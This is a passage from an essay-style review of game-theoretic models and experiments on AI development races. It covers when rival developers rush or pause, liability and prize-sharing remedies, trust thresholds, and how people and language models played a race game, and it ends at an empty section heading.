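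The two cases meet at k = 0.58, where the total risk is the same whether the developer rushes or withdraws. A larger D gives the developer more reason to rush when k is above that point and more reason to stay out when k is below it. D cancels only at k = 0.58, so Tan's result is a special case, but it is useful for showing why fear of a disaster doesn't automatically produce caution.

### When a larger risk supports restraint

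Other models of the same race leave more room for restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that each choose a steady or an accelerated pace. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people in most economic and military tasks, receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that stays steady while the other accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of being first.

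A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), before counting the danger. If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is less than c, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, the gain is 24. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

| What the countries do | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
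| Both stay steady | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| This country stays steady alone | 26 | 6 |

When c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 54 instead of 60, so neither wants to. But if the other country is already accelerating, joining it is better by 24 in both columns, because the country bears c either way and c cancels out, as in Tan. A larger risk can keep two countries from accelerating if they trust each other, but in this model it can't restrain a country that expects its rival to accelerate.

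Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. He thinks Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race has begun, while he describes a race already under way. Judging by the table, expectations seem to matter more than the stage of the race. Two developers in the middle of a race could still stop if each had good reason to think the other would.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they list this among the assumptions that could change their results. If c were 60 for each country when both accelerate and 30 when only one does, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 0 by accelerating too and 6 by staying steady, so restraint would be its best response. This resembles the running example when k is low, where rushing puts a second risky system into the world.

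The paper also includes a longer game in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from their research until it does. Restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. With c at 10 and a 10 percent chance of arrival each round, a steady country has to earn only about 1.6 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. With a 50 percent chance, it has to earn 14 more. A known deployment six months away leaves few rounds in which the gains from restraint could outweigh those from accelerating.

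Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a state might halt work on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but any win is safe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win.

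Their formulas give one threshold for pausing if the rival also pauses and another for pausing while the rival races. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology, a state should join a pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, and should pause alone if it would be at least 8.9 times as bad. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the benefits, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner takes everything but the technology is twice as uncertain, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

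Anyone who thinks superintelligence could end civilisation would probably consider that well over nine times as bad as winning is good. In this model, pausing can therefore be the better choice even against a rival that won't stop, because the state that pauses still wins 18 percent of the time, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12.

That argument is hard to apply to the careful developer. If its rival will certainly deploy at month six, a developer that has paused has no chance of being first, and the required cost rises without limit as that chance approaches zero. The argument is more useful when the rival may miss its date, because a developer that keeps its twelve-month schedule could still deploy first, with a safer system.

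A lead also makes pausing easier. If one state would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it should pause against a racing rival once a catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The state that is behind should pause against a racing rival only once a catastrophe is 16 times as bad. For some levels of harm, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This is the closest of their cases to a careful developer with a dismissive rival, although they assume that both states see the same danger.

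They believe that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are good evidence of public concern but weaker evidence of what governments would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

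### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A company may hurry because it wants the prize, because it ignores the harm it might do to others, or because it wants its profits soon. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in a model of three equal companies. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the programming in AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

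Another month of delay usually lowers the total danger, and a company accepts the delay if the reduction is at least as large as what Gan calls its hurdle. Companies acting under a common rule would wait a month for a 0.25 percent reduction in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. A racing company requires an 8.3 percent reduction. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience for profits, 0.50 from ignoring the danger to the other two companies, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

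When the companies race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6 percent.

Gan calculated the 7.5 rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and working out how strongly the prize would have to reward speed to make them do so. In the model, the contest therefore accounts for everything that the other two motives can't explain. If companies also hurry because each thinks itself the safest, or because their governments fear a foreign rival, the 7.5 includes that haste as if the prize had caused it.

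How much of the extra risk comes from the contest also depends on which factor is removed first. Gan first removed the contest while the companies still ignored the danger to each other, then did the reverse. The 75 percent figure for full-speed risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so he repeated the calculation with 25 percent.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
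|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two motives multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Removing either motive therefore slows the race greatly, and the average shares are a fairer measure than the first row alone. They suggest that the prize causes most of the haste if AI is extremely dangerous, but slightly less than half of it if the danger is lower.

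Gan also considers what happens if one company slows to the pace of the common rule on its own. The other two then cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the careful company no longer adding its own danger, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had not slowed.

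This is more encouraging than Tan's model, in which a player that steps aside leaves the danger unchanged. The results differ because each company in Gan's model adds its own risk during development, and one company winning the prize does not stop the others from doing harm.

### Making haste less rewarding

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is liability, which would require a developer to deposit a large sum before deploying and lose it if the system turned out to be unsafe. Only the leader faces this loss, so it does not cancel out. The second is prize-sharing, for example through a windfall clause, a binding promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. This makes second place less painful.

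The table uses the earlier example, with a cost of 10, an 80 percent chance of safety and a D of 100.

| Measure | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Second place earns 20% | 20.8 |
| Liability of 50 | 25 |
| Liability of 100 | 37.5 |
| Liability of 50, and second place earns 20% | 41.7 |
| Liability of 200 | 62.5 |
| Second place earns 40% | 62.5 |

Tan aims for 62.5 because at that value the two players' combined gains equal their combined losses. Reaching it through liability alone requires a deposit of 2D, twice one player's loss from the disaster. At that point the leader still expects to lose 20, counting its deposit, but the follower also expects to lose 20, so going first is no longer an advantage.

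The factor is two because there are two players. If ten parties would each lose 100 in a disaster, the technology would have to be worth 262.5 to justify the risk, and the liability would have to be 1,000. For a disaster that threatened everyone, no company could deposit enough. Tan accepts this and sees liability as most useful for disasters society would survive, where even a partial deposit helps.

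His account of when the developer loses the deposit is inconsistent. In his equations, the developer loses it only if the system proves unsafe, but in his description, the developer loses it whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The second rule needs a much smaller deposit, because losing 40 for certain deters a developer as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. It also works when a disaster would leave nobody to collect the money, but only if the certificate reliably shows that a system is safe.

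Liability could influence a rival that doesn't believe in catastrophes, because it still cares about losing money. But the authority that collects the deposit must have power over both companies. If only the careful developer had to pay, it might withdraw while its rival went ahead. And a company that expects to dominate everyone else by winning may think even an enormous deposit is worth paying.

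Prize-sharing works only if second place gets a large share, at least 40 percent in the example and almost 49 percent if D were 1,000. At 50 percent nobody wants to go first, because the follower earns as much without paying to deploy. Companies can share profits fairly easily, but a country can't share military dominance without giving it up, and the loser may be unable to enforce a promise to share once the winner is much more powerful.

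Sharing the prize also doesn't remove the saviour premium. Suppose second place earns 40 percent of the prize, and a developer believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 70 percent. With a D of 100, it would still prefer to lead for any prize above zero. With an added liability of 200, it would prefer to lead only for prizes above 200. So if a developer hurries because it thinks its system is safer, a reason to doubt that belief or a penalty for being wrong would do more to slow it than a share of its rival's profits.

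Gan finds that complete openness would end the contest. If every company immediately published its capabilities findings, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The result also depends on all the companies following the same path of progress. A dismissive rival that already has its own system would gain from the careful developer's findings without slowing down.

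Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies need an enforcer, and none exists between countries. He proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange for AI companies to share computing power and data, charge them a fee, and spend it on alignment research. This would make systems safer, lowering the survival threshold until it met the preemption threshold.

In the example, where second place earns 20 percent and D is 100, the thresholds would not meet until systems had about a 97 percent chance of being safe. If second place earned nothing, they would never meet while any risk remained. Kapelko acknowledges that this kind of cooperation also speeds up AI development, so the fee has to improve safety enough to make up for the lost time. He shows that the plan fails if too much of the research it funds makes models more capable.

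## How the rival's reaction alters the choice

So far we have assumed that the rival's system carries a 30 percent risk whatever the careful developer does. But even a dismissive company tests its product to some extent, if only because customers complain about faults, and a rival that hurries would have time for less of that testing.

Suppose the careful developer prepares to deploy just before month six. The rival hears of this and moves its own deployment to month four, which raises its risk to 40 percent. To come first, the developer now has to deploy just before month four, when its own system carries a risk of about 25 percent. With a prevented share (k) of 0.7, the chance of no catastrophe is

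0.75 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.66

If the developer had made clear from the start that it would not deploy, the rival would have had no reason to hurry, and the chance would have been 0.70. When the rival reacts this way, cutting safety time is better than not deploying only if k is above about 0.84, compared with 0.58 when the rival's date was fixed.

Once the rival has moved, the developer can no longer achieve a 0.70 chance of no catastrophe. Withdrawing then leaves the rival's 40 percent risk, so the chance of no catastrophe is 0.60, and going ahead is the better of two bad options. The harm came from the earlier decision to start preparations that the rival could see. If the developer doesn't know whether its rival will react, cutting is better than withdrawing as long as the chance of a reaction is below about 40 percent.

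The rival's reaction can also help, because a rival that mainly wants the prize may slow down when nobody else threatens to win it. In Gan's model, two racing companies cut back their capability research when a third slowed down. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a similar result from a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which a credible commitment to slower, safer work leads rivals to slow down too. If the rival responded to the developer's withdrawal by taking a little longer, and its risk fell from 30 to 25 percent, withdrawing would give 0.75, more than the 0.728 from cutting at k = 0.7.

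### A race that either firm can leave

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when one firm's decision to stop will persuade another to stop. They assume that the two firms advance at the same speed and that a firm can't restart once it has stopped. A later version of the paper justifies the second assumption by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. It is a strong assumption for AI companies, which paused training for weeks in 2026 and then resumed.

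A firm that stops developing still earns money from the technology it has built, but its profits shrink as its rival improves. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm and disappears once both firms have stopped.

Each firm compares the rate at which its own progress raises its profits with the hazard rate. If these are 0.5 and 0.2 a year, it continues. The hazard may grow as the technology advances, and once it passes 0.5, each firm would prefer that both stop. If each can see the other's decisions immediately and knows that the other reasons in the same way, they do stop, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. In the simplest version of the model, competing firms then take the technology no further than a monopolist would.

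Competition does more damage when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns this after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped is in the worst position, since its profits are shrinking and the hazard continues.

Their worked example uses a discount rate (r) of 0.1, a hazard (λ) of 1, a gain from the firm's own progress (α) of 0.5 and a loss from its rival's progress (β) of 0.25. If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 1 means a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year. The table gives the value of each outcome to a firm, in multiples of its current annual profit.

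| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms race forever | 1 / (r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops beside a rival that never stops | 1 / (r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| Both firms stop at once | 1 / r | 10 |

Each formula divides 1 by the rate at which the firm's expected profits shrink. When both firms race, discounting and the hazard shrink profits at a rate of 1.1 a year, but the combined effect of their progress offsets 0.25 of that, leaving 0.85. If a firm stops alone, it loses the benefit of its own progress while its rival's progress still reduces its profits, so its rate is 1.35. When both stop, profits shrink only through discounting.

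(These numbers break a condition stated in the paper, that r must exceed α − β. This does no harm here, because the hazard keeps all the values finite.)

Both firms would be more than eight times better off if they stopped together than if they raced. When each is certain that the other is rational, slow detection of a stop is only a small obstacle, because racing forever can be an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 years on average. Each firm would still rather stop second, so both may keep racing for a while, but quick detection keeps this delay short.

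### How much trust it takes to stop first

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. The crazy type is the formal counterpart of the dismissive rival. They use "trust" to mean a firm's belief that its rival is rational.

Suppose a rational rival would notice a stop almost immediately and stop too. The firm that stops first then gets 10 instead of 1.18, a gain of 8.82. If the rival is crazy, the firm gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. Stopping first is worthwhile when the odds that the rival is rational are greater than

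0.44 / 8.82 = 0.049

which corresponds to a chance of about 5 percent. So a firm that is 94 percent sure its rival will never stop should still stop first.

The threshold is this low because racing is so dangerous in the example. At a lower hazard of 0.6 a year (a 45 percent chance of disaster in the first year), the threshold would be about 13 percent. The threshold also rises if a stop takes longer to become known. If that takes two years on average, stopping first against a rational rival is worth only 3.2, and the threshold is about 17 percent.

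The firms could instead agree to stop together on a set date. When the date comes, each is tempted to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. With an average delay of two years, waiting for confirmation is worth about 5.5 against a rational rival, while stopping as agreed is worth 10. A firm that keeps the agreement therefore gains about 4.5 if the rival is rational and loses 0.44 if it is crazy, so stopping is the better choice if the rival has more than about a 9 percent chance of being rational.

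With a two-year delay, trust falls into three zones:

- Below 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, two rational firms may both stop on the agreed date or may both race forever. Either is an equilibrium, so the result depends on what each expects of the other.
- Above 17 percent, certain ruin is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected its rival to race forever would do better to stop first.

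Even in the highest zone, two rational firms may each wait for the other to stop. The chance that neither ever stops is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as crazy, the actual odds are 1 and the threshold odds are 0.21, so the chance is at most 4.4 percent.

### Why faster detection can undermine restraint

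When each firm can learn sooner whether the other has stopped, stopping first is easier because a rational rival will follow sooner. But breaking an agreement to stop together is also more tempting, because a firm loses little by racing until it finds out whether its rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to different delays.

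| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Trust needed to stop first | Trust needed to stop together |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 30% | 7% |
| 2 years | 17% | 9% |
| 1 year | 11% | 12% |
| 6 months | 8% | 18% |
| 1 month | 5% | 52% |

Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If the average delay is more than 28 months, they can stop together. If it is less than about seven months, either would be willing to stop first. Between those two lengths, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At this level of trust, an inspection scheme that shortened the delay from three years to one would therefore do harm, while one that shortened it to three months would do good.

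This result depends on there being no punishment for breaking the agreement. If a firm had to pay a large fine once its rival found out it had kept racing after the agreed date, faster detection would make waiting less attractive. Such a fine is possible between companies under the same government but would be much harder to collect between countries.

The low thresholds are encouraging for a developer whose rival only seems dismissive. In August, Fudenberg and Koh renamed trust "perceived rationality", which makes it clearer that two firms may both be willing to stop and still race to disaster because neither believes the other is willing.

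### When the rival really will never stop

If the developer is certain that its rival is the crazy type, racing is the better choice in the model, since racing forever is worth 1.18 and stopping alone only 0.74. This result rests on the assumption that the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so one firm's stopping does not lower the hazard at all while an equally advanced rival continues.

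In the running example, this resembles the case where the two systems' risks overlap completely. Staying out is safer when the risks are independent and k is low.

Stopping while the rival races becomes the better choice if it lowers the hazard by more than α, which is 0.5 here. If each racing firm added a hazard of 1, for a total of 2 when both race, racing would be worth 0.54 and stopping alone would still be worth 0.74, so even a selfish firm should stop when its rival never will.

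One possible drawback of leaving the race, which Fudenberg and Koh mention, is that the remaining firm may race for longer if the exit makes the race less dangerous. This matters if the rival fears disaster and might otherwise have stopped, but not if it truly dismisses the danger, since it would have continued anyway.

The recommendation can also change if the developer cares about more than its own profit, but only if stopping lowers the hazard. Otherwise, the rest of the world suffers the same disaster whether the developer races or not, and concern for others gives it no reason to stop. Suppose stopping lowers the hazard from 1 to 0.9. A selfish developer should still race, because stopping alone is worth only 0.80. A developer that also counts the harm to everyone else should stop if it values that harm at more than about 41 times its annual profit.

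For a company earning $10 billion a year, this is about $410 billion, far less than a global catastrophe would cost. The developer should stop even though its rival will race until disaster strikes, because delaying an enormous harm even slightly is worth more than the profits the developer gives up. A developer that seeks the lowest total risk should therefore change the payoffs in a model of two profit-seeking firms before using it to choose a strategy.

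*Racing to Ruin* also considers a risk that remains after firms stop, as the risk from a deployed system would. A firm then weighs its extra profit against the permanent increase in the hazard, and an existing danger makes it more reckless. Suppose an advance would raise a firm's profits by 10 percent and permanently add 0.02 a year to the hazard. If there was no hazard before, the added danger lowers the value of the firm's future profits by 17 percent, so the firm should refuse the advance. If the hazard was already 0.3, the loss is only about 5 percent, and the firm should accept it. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A careful company might fall into the same reasoning after month six, when the rival's system is already in use and one more risky system seems to make little difference.

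### Slowing down instead of stopping

Companies can usually slow down and later speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this by letting each firm choose any speed from zero to a maximum at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the maximum speed, and there is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, the hazard is positive and may grow the further the firm goes.

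If two firms start level on the safety line, they can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Pacing is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

to each firm, and racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

where h is the constant hazard that would make racing as costly as the actual, changing hazard does. Comparing the two, pacing is better for both firms when h is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth they give up by slowing down together.

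Take the same α and β as before, and let safety advance at half the maximum speed. The results are then as follows.

| Hazard from racing (h) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 a year | Racing |
| From 0.125 to 0.25 a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 a year | Pacing |

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down if the other is determined to race. Above the range's upper limit, (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races.

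This last result seems to contradict *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is always a mistake if the rival never stops. The results differ because here the developer that slows down has a lead. Until the rival catches up, the leader's speed determines the hazard, so slowing down makes everyone safer. The careful developer with a six-month lead is in the same position for six months.

Faster safety research also makes pacing easier. With a constant hazard, the two limits would fall to 0.05 and 0.10 if safety research advanced at 80 percent of the maximum speed. A company that slows down and shares its safety research would therefore help in two ways, provided its rivals use it.

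#### Letting the rival catch up

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, because catching up increases its profits and only the leader's technology creates danger. The leader may therefore pause or pace until the follower catches up, after which both move at the speed of safety.

One of the paper's examples shows that the leader's best choice depends on what happens after the follower catches up. The leader is on the safety line, with the follower slightly behind. If the leader races immediately and the follower also races, the leader's payoff is 0.3448. If the leader waits and the follower keeps racing after catching up, the payoff is 0.3396, because the leader has given up its entire lead for a short period of safety. If the leader waits and both pace once they are level, the same formulas give about 0.370.

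Waiting lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.005 if the follower races on and raises it by 0.025 if the follower paces. The leader should wait if it thinks the follower is at least 17 percent likely to pace. It will not wait if safety research is too far behind, because the pause would then be long and dangerous.

A careful developer that hopes to use its lead to negotiate may find that its rival is unwilling to slow down until it has caught up, when the lead is gone. If the rival is truly dismissive, the developer will have given up its lead for a temporary reduction in risk. That may still be worthwhile if the developer uses the time for safety work, but it will not produce a lasting truce.

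#### What hidden models do to an agreement

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. The rival can't see the model during the lag, so a firm can break a pacing agreement in secret. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

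An agreement can withstand more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With the same α, β and g as above, a constant hazard of 0.2 a year and a discount rate of 0.3, pacing can last as long as the lag is below about four and a half years. With a hazard of 0.13, just above the lower limit, the lag must be less than three months. Firms that greatly fear a race will not start one for a hidden lead, but at the lower hazard they only slightly prefer pacing, so a few months of secrecy is enough to tempt them.

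The paper assumes that a hidden model does no harm before deployment. If heavy internal use is also dangerous, a firm that races in secret risks a disaster sooner, which should deter it somewhat, but only if it recognises the danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies may gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

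Both firms in this model care only about profit and understand the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the harm to society. A rival that dismisses the hazard makes pacing harder to sustain, because it acts as though the hazard were below the lower limit, where racing is the only equilibrium.

### Telling a dismissive rival from a reluctant one

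A dismissive rival can be rational. With the numbers from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival has stopped gains by racing on alone if it believes the hazard is below 0.5 a year, and stops if it believes the hazard is higher. So two rational companies can react differently to the same pause because they disagree about the danger, and a company that is dismissive this year might change its mind after a serious accident.

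Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between countries to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. This conclusion assumes that both governments understand the danger and put survival first, so it can't be used to show that a particular rival does either.

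Both kinds of company race when everyone else does, so racing is weak evidence of which kind a company is. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that the strongest predictor of a player's unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice, which suggests that much racing is a reaction to others.

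Public statements are somewhat more useful. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a July appeal to Washington that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the statement should raise trust. But most signatories don't decide when their company deploys.

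In September, several heads of AI companies backed a slowdown. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Hassabis called Amodei's essay on pacing the "right path forward", and Musk proposed that competitors review each other's models before release. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said companies did not have to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

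These statements are good evidence that the executives want to be seen as reluctant racers. They are weaker evidence that the companies would slow down, because a dismissive company would also benefit from persuading its rivals to slow. Actions that a dismissive company would be unlikely to take are more convincing. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A company that cared only about winning would probably not want to delay raising money, although OpenAI might have had other reasons, such as a poor market for its shares.

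The careful developer could also test its rival by publicly delaying one step by a few weeks and seeing whether the rival does the same. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the rival is reluctant. A reluctant rival would match the delay 60 percent of the time, and a dismissive one would delay 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of chips. If the rival delays, the developer should raise its estimate to 40 percent. If the rival doesn't, the estimate should fall to just under 5 percent.

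A dismissive rival that understood the test could cheat by matching a short delay in the hope that the developer would then agree to a longer one. The developer could guard against this by making each delay slightly longer than the last and continuing only while the rival matches each one. It would also need to check that the rival had slowed its internal work, not just its announcements.

In the running example, the developer might offer to take its full twelve months if the rival also waits until month twelve. Suppose waiting would halve the rival's risk to 15 percent. If both then deployed, the chance of no catastrophe would be 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765, even without a defensive benefit from the careful system. If the rival refuses and keeps to month six, a developer that learns this in time can still deploy first, with a 0.728 chance of no catastrophe at k = 0.7. The offer is then worth making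 however unlikely the rival is to accept.

If the developer can't find out whether the rival accepts until after month six, a refusal leaves it with the 0.70 from not deploying. It should rely on the offer only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is above about 43 percent. The offer could also backfire by revealing that the developer is able to deploy early. If the rival responded by moving to month four, the developer would be back at 0.66. It would be safer to make the offer before visibly preparing for an early release, while the rival has less reason to read it as a threat.

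## How people, AI models and firms behave when they fall behind

Real competitors may not reason like the firms in these models. Experiments and past races give some idea of how a rival will react to a careful developer and how that developer may be tempted to behave.

### A race game with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a game in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs.

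In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe work advanced a player by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. It therefore lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew which would be the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

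Players also earned a little in every round. They got 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. Being unsafe therefore always earned a player more in a single round, but the winner of the race could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Tied players both faced this risk, but a player who lost the race did not.

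The table shows a player's average earnings when each side makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, two players earn far more if both stay safe. But a player whose rival is always safe can do better by being unsafe once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe round wins the prize at a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player earns about 99 points on average instead of 59.

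From the second round on, players chose unsafe work 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. They were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, although the experimenters had predicted they would be. The higher rate at 10 percent may be a response to the lower risk, but it may also reflect differences between the groups. The experimenters added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. Players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

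The opponent's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would choose the unsafe option. In a simple analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had been unsafe as after the opponent had been safe. A player who was unsafe half the time after a safe move would therefore be unsafe about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one. Another analysis allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout. In that analysis, for players who had just been safe, the odds were only about a third higher after an unsafe move by the opponent, and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless players being paired together by chance.

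The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player who was one step behind had about a third higher odds of making an unsafe choice than a player who was level, equivalent to a rise from 50 to 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which a player had been unsafe, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. The experimenters had not planned these analyses in advance, so a new experiment would have to confirm the results.

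The stakes were also small, since the prize was worth £2. More importantly, a setback cost only the winner's earnings, so losing the race protected a player completely. A catastrophe caused by either developer's system would harm everyone. People might be more careful when other people's lives are at risk, or less careful because a company bears only a small part of the harm it causes.

### Language models in the same race

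*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested AI language models in this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, play was unsafe 17 percent of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was 54 percent, close to the human figure of 56 percent. Three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

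The next table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk. The first row is the prediction of a theory, explained below, in which players imitate whoever earns the most.

| Share of unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
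| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor these models changed their behavior nearly as sharply between 60 and 90 percent risk as the theory predicts. The Gemini models did become more careful as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano was careful at every risk level.

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. It was probably also safe at the middle level, since its overall unsafe rate was 33 percent. If so, it made the best choices for two identical players, who earn slightly more by both being unsafe than by both being safe when the risk is 10 percent, but much less when it is 60 or 90 percent. A player can safely show this restraint if it knows that its opponent will reason in exactly the same way, but a developer facing a dismissive rival has no such assurance.

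People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of play into eleven common patterns, excluding about an eighth that fitted none. People showed all eleven patterns, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A model can therefore have an average close to the human one and still be a poor stand-in for people.

GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time in races with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players rose. GPT-5.4-nano was much less safe in these races than against a single opponent, but the payoffs and instructions also differed, so the number of rivals may not be the reason.

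GPT-5-nano seemed to act less safely when it fell behind, making unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position. When the instructions said GPT-5-nano's company was run by someone who liked risk, it was instead least safe when leading. This may be only because unsafe moves put a player in the lead.

The models' instructions affected their choices far more than a player's position did. Changing the description of the company's head from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used such a model to help plan a release could largely determine the advice it got by changing a sentence in the instructions.

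It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. That result doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 had the same trouble, but it is a good reason to test understanding before drawing conclusions about strategy.

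### When careful conduct spreads

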